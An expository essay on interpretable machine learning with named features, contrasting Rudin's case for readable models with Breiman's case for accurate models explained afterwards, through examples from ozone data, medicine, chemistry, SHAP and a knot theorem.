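# Whether interpretable models over named features show scientists what drives a prediction

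## Named features, simple models and the meanings of insight

A predictive model is a formula or procedure that uses measurements of a case to estimate something unknown about it, such as a patient's chance of survival or the hardness of an alloy. Scientists fit these models to past cases. They often care less about the estimates than about what drives the outcome, which they hope to learn from the fitted model.

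The hope that scientists can learn from a model what drives a prediction is most natural when its inputs are named features. These are variables whose meaning experts in the field already know, such as age, blood pressure or atomic radius, but not the brightness of one pixel. With named features, a scientist can read the weights in a simple formula, or compute a score for each input, and conclude, for example, that temperature matters most. People disagree about how much such a conclusion is worth. Some of the disagreement is over evidence, but much of it arises because writers use "interpretable" and "drives" to mean different things.

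### Four models of ozone

R, a programming language for statistics, comes with a table of daily air measurements from New York between May and September 1973. According to R Documentation's *New York Air Quality Measurements*, the table records early-afternoon ozone in parts per billion, solar radiation in langleys (a unit of energy per area), wind speed in miles per hour and temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. Of the 153 days, 111 have all four readings. The task is to predict ozone from solar radiation, wind speed and temperature.

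A linear regression gives each feature a fixed weight, or coefficient, and adds up the results. Fitting it means finding the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible in total. A worked answer from the University of Auckland arrives at this formula:

ozone = −64.2 + 0.060 × sun + 1.65 × temperature − 3.34 × wind

On May 1 the sun reading was 190, the temperature 67 and the wind 7.4. The formula gives −64.2 + 11.4 + 110.6 − 24.7, or 33.1 parts per billion, while the instruments measured 41.

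A decision tree sorts days into groups and predicts the average of each group. The software that builds the tree tries every feature and every cut-off, keeps the cut that leaves the two groups most uniform, and repeats the search inside each group. In a tree from the University of New Mexico, the best first cut is at 82.5 degrees. The 77 cooler days average 27 parts per billion, and the 34 hotter ones average 77. Further cuts produce eight groups. May 1 was below 82.5 degrees, with wind above 7.15, sun above 79.5 and a temperature below 77.5, which puts it in a group of 32 days that average 21.0.

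A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees. The software builds each tree from a random sample of the days and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each cut, so the trees differ and their errors partly cancel. The University of New Mexico forest has 500 trees, and its features also include the month and the day of the month. It predicts 30.9 for May 1.

| Day | Sun | Wind | Temperature | Measured ozone | Linear regression | Tree | Forest |
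|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 | 190 | 7.4 | 67 | 41 | 33.1 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| May 2 | 118 | 8.0 | 72 | 36 | 35.0 | 21.0 | 23.7 |
| May 3 | 149 | 12.6 | 74 | 12 | 24.8 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| May 4 | 313 | 11.5 | 62 | 18 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 22.1 |

The tree gives all four days the same number because they fall into the same group. The table isn't a fair comparison of the models' accuracy, because the regression and the tree had these days in their fitting data, while each forest figure averages only the trees whose random sample left that day out.

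A neural network also starts with weighted sums, but it applies a curved function to each sum and then combines the results. Colorado State University's *Neural networks with the nnet package* gives a tiny example, using a related dataset of 330 days in Los Angeles in 1976. Its three features are the temperature, the height of the inversion layer (warm air that traps pollution beneath it) and the temperature at the base of that layer. The software first rescales every variable to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two "hidden units" each take a weighted sum of the three features and convert it to a number between 0 and 1. The prediction is −1.15 + 4.47 × unit one − 0.69 × unit two.

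On a day with average readings, unit one comes to 0.25, unit two to 0 and the prediction to −0.04, which is almost average ozone. If the temperature rises by one standard deviation, unit one goes to 0.46 and the prediction to 0.90. Unit two has such large weights that it is nearly always at 0 or 1, and it switches to 1 mainly when the inversion is low. A patient reader can follow the whole network, which has eleven weights. Its reported error implies that it accounts for about 73 percent of the variation in ozone, compared with 65 percent for a linear regression on the same three features in the University of Girona's *Chapter 11 Additive models*. Both figures come from the days used to fit the models.

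### Named inputs and simple form

All four models take named inputs, but some are much easier for a person to follow than others. Naming the inputs and keeping the model simple are separate choices, though people often confuse them. A neural network can take named inputs such as temperature and wind, while a linear regression can take two hundred unnamed columns, or codes produced by another network. With such inputs, a person can read the regression's weights but can't tell what they refer to.

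Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the two properties separate names. A model is "simulatable" if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is "decomposable" if every part of it, including the inputs, has an intuitive meaning, which rules out models built on anonymous or heavily engineered features. Linear models don't necessarily have either property. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also cites work on clinical records in which linear models nearly matched the accuracy of neural networks only after researchers had re-engineered the inputs so heavily that the individual features lost their plain meaning.

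Here, an interpretable model is one whose form lets a person follow how it turns inputs into a prediction. A black-box model is one that is too complex to follow or whose owner withholds its workings. The term "interpretable features" describes only the inputs, so a model that uses them may still be a black box.

### Why random forests sit on the border

Random forests are much harder to interpret than the single decision trees they combine. Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests, graded both in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), and people still quote his grades. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because tracing how a hundred trees together produce a prediction is "a Herculean task".

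*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) compares the length and accuracy of models that predict household income from answers to a large American social survey. A single tree takes four sentences to write out and accounts for 28 percent of the variation in income among people outside the training data. An ensemble of 500 trees, grown one after another, each on the errors that the earlier ones left, accounts for 55 percent but would take 32,000 sentences to write out.

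Many scientists still treat forests as interpretable because the software also ranks the named features. Each feature's score reflects how much the errors grow when the software shuffles that feature's values. For the New York forest, temperature scores 43.7, wind 22.8, sun 10.9, day of the month 4.5 and month 3.8. An online tutorial on the same data, *Random Forests*, acknowledges that people sometimes call forests black boxes, but it also compares a large importance score to a large coefficient in a linear model, with the warning that the score has no plus or minus sign. The regression's wind coefficient of −3.34 shows that predicted ozone falls as the wind rises, whereas the forest's score of 22.8 shows only that wind is useful for its predictions.

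Such a ranking is a post-hoc explanation, meaning a description of a model's behaviour produced by a separate calculation after training. Breiman's F seems right for the forest itself, since nobody can follow 500 trees. Scientists instead read a five-number summary of the forest, which looks like insight largely because the numbers have familiar names beside them.

### What "drives the prediction" can mean

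Someone who says that temperature drives ozone in New York could be describing the model's arithmetic. In the linear regression, one more degree adds 1.65 parts per billion to the prediction when sun and wind stay the same. That is true of the formula whether or not the formula describes New York well.

They could instead mean that temperature carries information about ozone, so that anyone predicting ozone would do worse without it. This is a claim about the data, and the model's arithmetic may not reflect it. If the table also held readings from a second, equally good thermometer, a tree might make all its cuts on the first and never use the second, though the second would carry just as much information about ozone on its own.

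Or they could mean that ozone would change if the temperature changed. This is a causal claim, and usually the one that a doctor or an engineer needs. Lipton retells a case in which a model of pneumonia deaths gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The model did compute this, and patients with asthma did survive more often in the hospital's records, presumably because doctors treated them more aggressively. Anyone who concluded that asthma was protective and gave these patients less care could have killed them.

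Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, distinguish two kinds of error that can arise when researchers use a model to learn about the world. A description of the model can misstate what the model learned, which they call a failure of descriptive accuracy. The model can also approximate the data poorly, which is a failure of predictive accuracy. Using a short formula as the model almost eliminates the first kind of error but does not reduce the second. Neither kind of accuracy shows which relationships are causal. Murdoch and colleagues state that interpretation methods cannot distinguish causal relationships from other relationships. They think these methods can suggest causes, which researchers must then check with causal analysis and experiments.

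One reason for the gap is that the table may lack a variable that matters. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) points out that a feature can appear "important" because the model is tracking an omitted variable that varies with it, in which case the feature's importance is not a guide to action. The New York table has no column for traffic or for the gases from which ozone forms. If those vary with the weather, some of the effect attributed to temperature is actually theirs.

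Simple models do not close this gap either, and their best-known advocate, the computer scientist Rudin (2025), agrees. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, she argues that researchers can investigate causes without relying on any single model, simple or complex, and that interpretability is worth having for other reasons.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) draws a related distinction. It uses "interpretability" for a model's structure, meaning how well a person can understand, or at least approximate, the way the model reaches its output. It uses "explainability" for the model's scientific content, meaning how well a person can connect that structure to what the field already knows. The regression's weight of 0.060 on sunlight is interpretable as it stands, and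 it becomes explainable when a chemist links it to the reactions that make ozone in sunlit air. The paper's example of interpretability without explainability is the set of short formulas that describe how the density of dark matter varies within the halos around galaxies. Astronomers know how each parameter shapes the curve but cannot say why the curve has that form.

By this standard, Gambhir and colleagues rate ensembles of trees "somewhat interpretable", well above Breiman's grade of F, though they warn that any such ranking is subjective. They also use "explain" more strictly than is common, since the word often covers any description of a model's behaviour. A link to known science still doesn't prove a cause, because people are good at finding a chemical explanation for whatever ranking of features the software produces.

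### Where the views part

Many different models can predict a dataset about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same death. He trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three features, using different random starting weights, and got 32 distinct models of about equal accuracy, each giving a different picture of the data.

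Scientists and statisticians disagree about what to do, and fall into three groups. Rudin argues for fitting a model simple enough to read directly, because for most noisy tables of named features some such model predicts about as well as any black box. Breiman advised finding the most accurate model first and explaining it afterwards, because a model that predicts badly is a poor source of information about nature. A third group trusts neither approach without knowledge of the data-generating process, meaning whatever produced the data, including how they were measured. This is because even a weight that everyone reads correctly may belong to a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

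## The case for a simple model that scientists can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected to the common practice of explaining a black box afterwards with a second, simpler model. She had courts, hospitals and power grids in mind rather than laboratories, but her argument matters to scientists too because it depends on whether people can find the mistakes in a model.

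### An explanation that differs from its model

If an explanation reproduced everything a black box computes, it would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the black box. So an explanation that can't replace the black box must differ from it somewhere, and the user usually can't tell where. Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with the black box in 90 percent of cases. It is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a person who receives the explanation for one case doesn't know whether that case is among them.

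An explanation that matches a black box's predictions can also be wrong about what drives them, because two models can reach the same predictions from different inputs. If the New York table had identical readings from two thermometers, the black box could use only the first and its explanation only the second. Their predictions would agree on every day, but the explanation would be based on a thermometer that the black box never uses.

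Rudin's real example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped predict them even after accounting for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so if the effect of age is curved and the model fits it with a straight line, including race can reduce the resulting error even if COMPAS doesn't use it. The company keeps the formula secret, so outsiders can't check whether it includes race.

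An interpretable model avoids this problem because its formula is the explanation. In the ozone regression, 1.65 parts per billion per degree is the number the calculation uses. Experts can compare that number with what they know and correct the model if it looks wrong. They can also see which factors the model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though a published formula would make the omission obvious.

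Rudin's phrase "Explanations must be wrong" is stronger than her argument, because a description can leave things out without being false. For example, it is true that shuffling temperature raises the New York forest's errors more than shuffling wind does, even though nobody could rebuild the forest from that fact. Rudin nearly concedes this when she suggests calling such descriptions "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Her warning still applies to anyone who mistakes a summary for the model's calculation. She also says that "explanation" in this debate means understanding how a model works, not how the world works.

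Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue that most black boxes don't give each feature a score as part of their calculation, so a method that estimates such scores afterwards may be estimating something that doesn't exist. They call the result a rationalization. They want the model to build its prediction directly from the explanation, through a simple operation on features that people understand, and they write that linear models "exemplify readability". But they think linear models predict too weakly, especially for images and other data that don't come in tables. They propose a neural network that computes a new set of linear weights for each case and applies them to the inputs.

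One of their experiments counts against relying on faithfulness alone. They took a version of the network that computes the weights more crudely and trained it on artificial images of shapes. It classified the images accurately, and its weights did produce its predictions, but those weights picked out the relevant shapes hardly better than chance.

### What makes a formula readable

Rudin's argument needs models that people can follow, and *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) examines why some models are so easy to follow. In a linear model, each weight gives the strength of one input, and the contributions add up. The same change in an input also has the same effect everywhere, which is true of no other kind of model. In the ozone regression, an extra degree changes the prediction by the same amount on a cool day as on a hot one, so someone who knows how the formula behaves at one point knows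 how it behaves at every point.

Trees are readable for a different reason. A few yes-or-no questions completely describe each group of days in the New York tree, so the reader can start with the whole tree and work down. But the reader can't tell from the prediction for one group, such as 21.0, what the tree predicts for the group next to it. Räz looks for a mathematical property that would explain both kinds of readability and doesn't find one. For instance, a tree's predictions jump at each cut-off, while a linear model's change smoothly.

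Both kinds of readability decrease gradually. Räz identifies four things that reduce them: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complicated interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. These don't combine into a single score. A small tree can contain several interactions and still be easy to read, even if the table has hundreds of columns, because the reader can ignore the columns the tree doesn't use. A tree that grows without limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly, but by then it is too large for anyone to read.

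Between the straight line and the black box lies the generalized additive model, or GAM. It replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

prediction = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(heart rate) + f₃(temperature) + …

The contributions still add up, so the reader can look at one graph per feature instead of one number. For a yes-or-no outcome, a last step converts the total into a probability. In her 2025 essay, Rudin counts GAMs as simple, along with any other model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. She thinks straight lines are often too simple. For example, the risk that a released prisoner will offend again falls with age and then levels off, which a single weight on age can't represent.

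Räz limits his analysis to understanding a model and sets aside using the model to understand the world. He acknowledges that a linear model can change a great deal when researchers add or drop inputs, but he treats this as a problem for understanding the world. His account therefore explains why people understand a short formula so easily, whether or not the formula is true.

### New York's manholes

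Readable models are supposed to add to knowledge of the world by letting experts notice what is wrong. Rudin says she learned this from a project she joined in 2007. Con Edison, which runs New York's underground electrical network, wanted to know which manholes were most likely to catch fire or explode so that it could inspect those first.

*Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues, 2014) describes very messy records. Some of the cable data went back to the 1880s. The fullest record of past trouble was more than 150,000 tickets that dispatchers had typed in their own shorthand while directing repairs. The team found more than 38 ways of writing "service box".

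The researchers tried boosting, which adds up many small models, each trained to correct earlier mistakes, and support vector machines, which can draw complicated boundaries between classes. Neither did better than logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. Rudin reports that the methods differed by at most 1 percent on any fixed version of the data. Changing the data helped much more than changing the method. The power engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team repair the dataset and restate the problem. After many such rounds, the most accurate models were short and used meaningful features.

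One of the best ideas came from an engineer, Steve Ierome, who believed that minor incidents at a manhole gave warning of serious ones. He turned out to be right, though the researchers couldn't read the tickets at first and didn't trust them. In a blind test in the Bronx, the team ranked the manholes using data from before mid-2008. The top tenth of the list accounted for 44 percent of the serious events in 2009.

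The project shows that experts who can inspect the work find faults in it. It is weaker evidence that the form of the model made the difference. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool that gathered the data on one manhole into a profile for experts to review. These profiles helped the team discard outliers and "falsely predictive features". But an analyst could print the same profile next to a random forest's prediction. The project also used a support vector machine, which is hard to interpret, to sort the tickets into serious and minor events. Rudin and colleagues, who knew the data well, judged that black-box models were "not useful nor convincing" for data this complex. But nobody repeated the project with a black box and the same engineers.

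The company also can't tell what to fix from the most useful features, which included a manhole's history of trouble and the number and age of its cables. Old smoking incidents and new fires both come from decaying insulation and a weak local network, so the incidents are a symptom of the problem and don't cause the fires. A symptom can rank manholes for inspection as well as a cause can, but to prevent fires the company has to repair the cables.

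### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia model that Lipton uses as a warning came from a mid-1990s project. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced plain if-then rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

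Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked doctors about the rule at its next meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real and that aggressive treatment was only part of the explanation. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care.

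The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns that the network might have learned and the rules had not revealed. They chose logistic regression instead. That model also treated asthma as protective, but the error was in a single visible weight, which anyone could set to zero or reverse.

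In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues went back to one of the old datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. They fitted a GAM with a few extra terms for pairs of features, and it predicted slightly better than a random forest. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. The rule-based system had never produced a rule about chest pain, but Caruana believes that the neural network had learned the pattern without anyone noticing, which would justify the team's caution in the 1990s.

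The graphs also exposed an oddity in the records. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the dataset had no recorded rates in that range. Whoever prepared it had entered zero for the 91 percent of patients whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured. A single importance score for heart rate would not have shown this.

So the readable models did what Rudin hopes for by letting doctors see and reject the dangerous causal reading that asthma protects people with pneumonia. But nobody could have found the right explanation by studying the curves, because none of the 46 features records how quickly patients reached a hospital or how intensively doctors treated them. The doctors knew from experience that people with asthma tended to get faster and more intensive care. This explanation is very plausible, but an experiment to confirm it would have meant withholding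 care from people with asthma.

Editing the model has the same limitation. If an analyst sets the asthma term to zero, asthma no longer counts as a reason for less care, but the model still can't estimate how asthmatic patients would do without treatment. If a doctor redraws the term to show a higher risk, the new number is the doctor's own estimate. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the original term, while a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. He also warns that deleting the asthma column before training doesn't solve the problem, presumably because features correlated with asthma would take over part of its effect.

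The doctors caught the asthma rule because it contradicted what they already believed. The same GAM gives cancer patients a higher risk, as expected, and Caruana and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including the cancer itself, drugs that suppress the immune system, and time spent in hospital. The curve doesn't show which of these raises the risk. The doctors would probably have missed a misleading weight that pointed in the expected direction.

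### A slope that reveals a mechanism

Chemistry has a linear model whose slope does say something about how the world works. Louis Hammett, a chemist at Columbia University, published it in 1937. It concerns molecules such as benzoic acid, in which a reacting group is attached to a ring of six carbon atoms. Chemists can attach a second group, or substituent, elsewhere on the ring, where it pulls electrons away from the reacting group or pushes them towards it. Hammett found that the effect on the speed of a reaction follows a simple formula:

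log(k/k₀) = ρσ

Here k is the rate constant, a measure of the reaction's speed, when the substituent is present, and k₀ is the rate constant when a hydrogen atom takes its place. The number σ (sigma) is assigned to the substituent, and the number ρ (rho) to the reaction.

Chemists get σ from a separate measurement, the effect of the substituent on the strength of benzoic acid in water at 25 °C. When the acid gives up a proton, it becomes negatively charged. A group that pulls electrons away stabilizes that charge, which makes the acid stronger. A nitro group on the opposite side of the ring makes it about six times stronger, so its σ is the logarithm of 6, or 0.78. A methoxy group in the same position pushes electrons towards the acid group and has a σ of −0.27.

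To study a different reaction, such as the breakdown of ethyl benzoate by alkali, a chemist measures its speed with several substituents and plots log(k/k₀) against σ. The points lie close to a straight line with a slope, ρ, of about 2.5. The formula then gives these speeds for substituents opposite the reacting group:

| Substituent | σ | 2.5 × σ | Speed relative to hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro | 0.78 | 1.95 | 89 |
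| Chloro | 0.23 | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Hydrogen | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Methyl | −0.17 | −0.43 | 0.38 |
| Methoxy | −0.27 | −0.68 | 0.21 |

The positive slope means the reaction goes faster when the substituent pulls electrons away. Chemists infer that negative charge builds up near the ring during the slow step. This fits the accepted mechanism, in which a negatively charged hydroxide ion attacks the carbon atom next to the ring. Because the slope is greater than 1, the reaction is more sensitive to substituents than the acidity of benzoic acid is. A negative slope suggests that positive charge builds up, as happens when a chloride ion breaks away and leaves a positively charged carbon.

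This reading depends on how chemists run the experiments and where σ comes from, as well as on the straight line. Chemists make a series of molecules that differ only in the substituent, and they run every reaction in the same solvent at the same temperature. Hammett excluded substituents right next to the reacting group because they also physically obstruct it, which would have mixed a second influence into the slope. The chemist decides which molecule gets which substituent, so there is no counterpart to the extra care that doctors gave asthmatic patients. σ already had a meaning before anyone fitted the line, because it came from another reaction and chemists had a theory of how substituents move electrons.

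Chemists also use that theory when the points don't fall on a straight line. If the points follow a curve, they suspect that the mechanism or its slow step has changed partway along the series. In reactions that form a positive charge next to the ring, groups such as methoxy speed up the reaction more than their σ values predict, because they can share electrons with the charge directly, so chemists drew up a second scale of σ values for these reactions. Even a good straight-line fit seldom establishes the mechanism by itself, because more than one mechanism can put negative charge in the same place. Chemists use other evidence to choose among them, such as tracing labelled oxygen atoms through the reaction.

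The ozone regression uses much the same equation, with a slope of 1.65 for temperature. But no experimenter set the temperature in New York in 1973, and the hot days differed from the cool ones in many other ways.

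## The case for the most accurate model, explained afterwards

In the mid-1970s, Breiman worked as a consultant on forecasting the next day's ozone in Los Angeles, so that officials could warn people twelve hours earlier. The project had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. The analysts fitted large linear regressions to the first five years, dropped the weaker variables, added squared terms and interactions, and tested the result on the last two years. The regression failed because it gave too many false alarms.

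Breiman came to believe that scientists who read the weights in a badly fitting formula learn about the formula and may learn nothing about nature. The standard tests of fit don't protect them. When he ran these tests on simulated data with seven features and a known amount of curvature, they didn't reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. He wanted people to judge a model by how well it predicts cases outside the training data. The better those predictions, he thought, the more people could trust what the model shows about the variables.

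Breiman had no objection to a simple model where scientists know the mechanism well enough to write down the equation and only need to estimate its numbers. Hammett's equation comes close to that. But nobody knows an equation that describes a sick patient, and in such cases he put accuracy first. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," he wrote. He pointed out that physicists studying nuclear reactions don't treat atoms as hard balls just because that model is easier to understand.

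The comparison with physics makes random forests seem easier to understand than they are. The equations of quantum mechanics are hard to solve, but they are short and physicists know what each symbol stands for. A forest of five hundred trees can't be summarized that way, so Breiman needed to show that people could still get reliable information from it.

### Which variables matter in hepatitis

Breiman's main example was a set of records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 features for each patient. He fitted a logistic regression and a random forest, and tested each 100 times on a random tenth of the patients that he had left out of the fitting.

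He ranked the features in the logistic regression by dividing each weight by its estimated uncertainty, which is common practice. Variables 7 and 11 came first. For the forest he used the shuffling scores, which put variables 12 and 17 first. He then fitted models using only the top features.

| Model | Features | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | none | 20.6 |
| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4 |
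| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9 |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7 |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3 |
| Random forest | all 19 | 12.3 |
| Random forest | 12 | 14.3 |
| Random forest | 17 | 14.3 |

The two features that looked most important in the logistic regression predict worse than simply predicting that everyone survives. Either of the two that looked most important in the forest predicts nearly as well as all 19 features, and using both is no better than using one. Breiman found that these two are highly correlated and that either can replace the other.

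He refers to the variables only by number. In the data file, number 12 is ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and number 17 is albumin, a protein that the liver makes. Ascites and low albumin are both signs of a failing liver. A doctor would expect to see them together, because a badly damaged liver makes less albumin and low albumin helps fluid collect. The forest's ranking is good information about who will die, but it doesn't show that draining the fluid would save anyone.

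The statistician Bradley Efron, who had analysed the same records, was less impressed. In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, he reported that variable 12 or 17 had appeared important in 60 percent of his resampled datasets, but variable 19 had in 59 percent. He asked in what sense any of them was "important". Breiman replied that the question had puzzled him on and off for some time, and that importance did not yet have a satisfactory theoretical definition.

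The example is also small, since the difference between 17.4 and 12.3 percent is about eight patients. Logistic regression on ascites alone, a readable model in the same table, does fairly well. It makes fewer errors than logistic regression on all the variables, and about five more than the full forest. This fits Rudin's reply to Breiman that he dismissed simple models after trying only crude ones. But Breiman knew to try ascites because of the forest's results.

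That suggests a use for a black box even if nobody explains it, which is to show how much a readable model is missing. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

If the forest's 12.3 percent stands in for the best achievable error, the full logistic regression has a completeness of 3.2/8.3, or 39 percent, and the regression on ascites alone has 59 percent. Low completeness means that the same features hold more information than the model uses, whereas if completeness is high, better predictions require measuring something new. Liang reports that economists' formulas for how people value simple lotteries are nearly complete by this standard, so in that case comparison with the black box gives people a reason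 to trust the readable model.

### Shapley values

Shuffling gives one score per feature for a whole dataset. A doctor may instead want to know why a model predicts a high risk for one patient. The most popular method for this is SHAP, which uses an idea that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Shapley wanted to divide a joint profit fairly among partners when the value of each partner's work depends on who else takes part. SHAP treats the features as the partners and divides among them the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction.

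Let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in a set S have this case's values and the other features vary. The Shapley value of feature j, out of p features, is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. The second is what j contributes when it is added to S. So the Shapley value is j's average contribution over all possible orderings.

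Suppose a model predicts ozone from just two facts, whether a day is hot and whether it is calm:

| | Windy | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 20 | 30 |
| Hot | 40 | 90 |

If the four kinds of day are equally common, the average prediction is 45. On a hot, calm day the prediction is 90, so there are 45 units to share out. The average prediction is (40 + 90)/2 = 65 if we know only that the day is hot, and (30 + 90)/2 = 60 if we know only that it is calm.

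If heat comes first, it adds 65 − 45 = 20, and calm then adds 90 − 65 = 25. If calm comes first, it adds 60 − 45 = 15, and heat then adds 90 − 60 = 30. Averaging the two orders gives heat (20 + 30)/2 = 25 and calm (25 + 15)/2 = 20. These add up to 45, the difference between this prediction and the average. Shapley values always add up to this difference, however many features there are.

Computing exact SHAP values directly means going through every set of features, and twenty features form about a million sets. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found a way to compute exact values for random forests and similar models without doing this. Their method made SHAP practical for the kind of model that scientists often fit to tables of named features.

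The exact total only partly resolves Rudin's complaint that explanations misdescribe their models, because someone who knows that heat contributed 25 and calm air 20 on this day still can't work out the prediction for a hot, windy day.

The phrase "the other features vary" can also mean two different things. In the table with two identical thermometers, a model that uses only the first might predict 24 units above average for a hot day. One version of SHAP draws the missing readings from all days, even if that pairs a hot reading on one thermometer with a cool reading on the other. It gives the first thermometer 24 and the second 0, which correctly describes the model's arithmetic. Another version draws the missing readings only from days that match the known readings. It gives each thermometer 12, because each carries the same information about the prediction. Both sets of values add up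 to 24, and neither is a causal claim.

### When explanations disagree

Different explanation methods often give different answers for the same model, which complicates explaining a black box afterwards. The ozone example shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. An older method, partial dependence, sets a feature to one value in every case and averages the predictions. Hot days average 65 and calm days average 60, so partial dependence gives heat 20 and calm 15, the amounts by which those averages exceed the overall average. SHAP gave 25 and 20. The methods differ because the model adds an extra 10 units when a day is both hot and calm, which SHAP splits between the two features and partial dependence leaves out.

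In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose a test that puts such methods on the same scale. They turn an explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it assigns to the features, then measure how closely it reproduces the black box's predictions for new cases. In the ozone example, partial dependence would give 45 + 20 + 15 = 80 for a hot, calm day instead of the model's 90. It would be off by 10 on all four kinds of day but still account for 86 percent of the variation in the model's predictions.

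They ran the test on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones with four families of model. They compared partial dependence, SHAP, LIME (which fits a small linear model around each case) and accumulated local effects (which adds up the changes in prediction over short steps in a feature). The best method depended on whether the features were correlated. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, no sum of separate effects can beat partial dependence, and SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence in the tests with independent features. On the real data, where features were correlated, SHAP did best.

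They also damaged some explanations on purpose to test whether existing quality scores would detect the damage. Scores that reward simple or sparse explanations rated the damaged versions higher. So a scientist can't settle a disagreement between two methods by picking the one with the better published quality score.

This makes the disagreement easier to manage, since most scientific tables have correlated features and the results favour SHAP for such tables. But explanations are mainly compared with the black box's predictions, so one could score perfectly and still describe a model that is wrong about the world. An explanation is most safely used as a lead to check by other means.

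### A theorem about knots

Mathematicians can check a lead by proving it. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, and mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney used a neural network to look for an unknown relationship between two kinds of measurement on knots.

A knot in mathematics is a closed loop in space. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same when the loop is bent but not cut. Some invariants describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Others, such as a whole number called the signature, come from algebra. The mathematicians suspected that the geometry contained information about the signature, but nobody had found a connection.

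They computed about a dozen geometric invariants for roughly 2.7 million knots and trained a network to predict the signature from them. It was right for 78 percent of knots outside the training data, against 25 percent for a baseline. To see which inputs mattered, they calculated how steeply the network's error changed with each input and averaged the size of that slope over all the knots. The three inputs that stood out were a length, λ (lambda), and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number, μ (mu). A new network with only these three inputs predicted just as well.

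The mathematicians thought about what the three numbers meant and combined them into a new quantity, which they called the natural slope:

slope = real part of λ/μ

When the researchers plotted the slope against the signature, the points lay close to a straight line, and the signature was about half the slope. A linear model with the slope as its only input was also right 78 percent of the time, so studying the black box had led them to a readable model that was just as accurate.

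Their first conjecture was that twice the signature differs from the slope by no more than a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets agreed with it, but it was false. The team built about 36,000 knots from particular kinds of braid, and some of them broke the rule. They then added the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes, and proved that

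|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

for some constant c and every knot of the type they studied. The full proof is in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021).

The network contributed by narrowing a dozen candidate inputs to three. This was useful because the inputs were named: λ and μ describe directions on a surface around the knot, so a geometer can see what dividing one by the other means. If the three inputs had been unnamed, the team would have had an accurate predictor but probably no theorem. The proof doesn't depend on the network or on the method used to explain it, so the theorem holds even if the explanation was unfaithful to the network.

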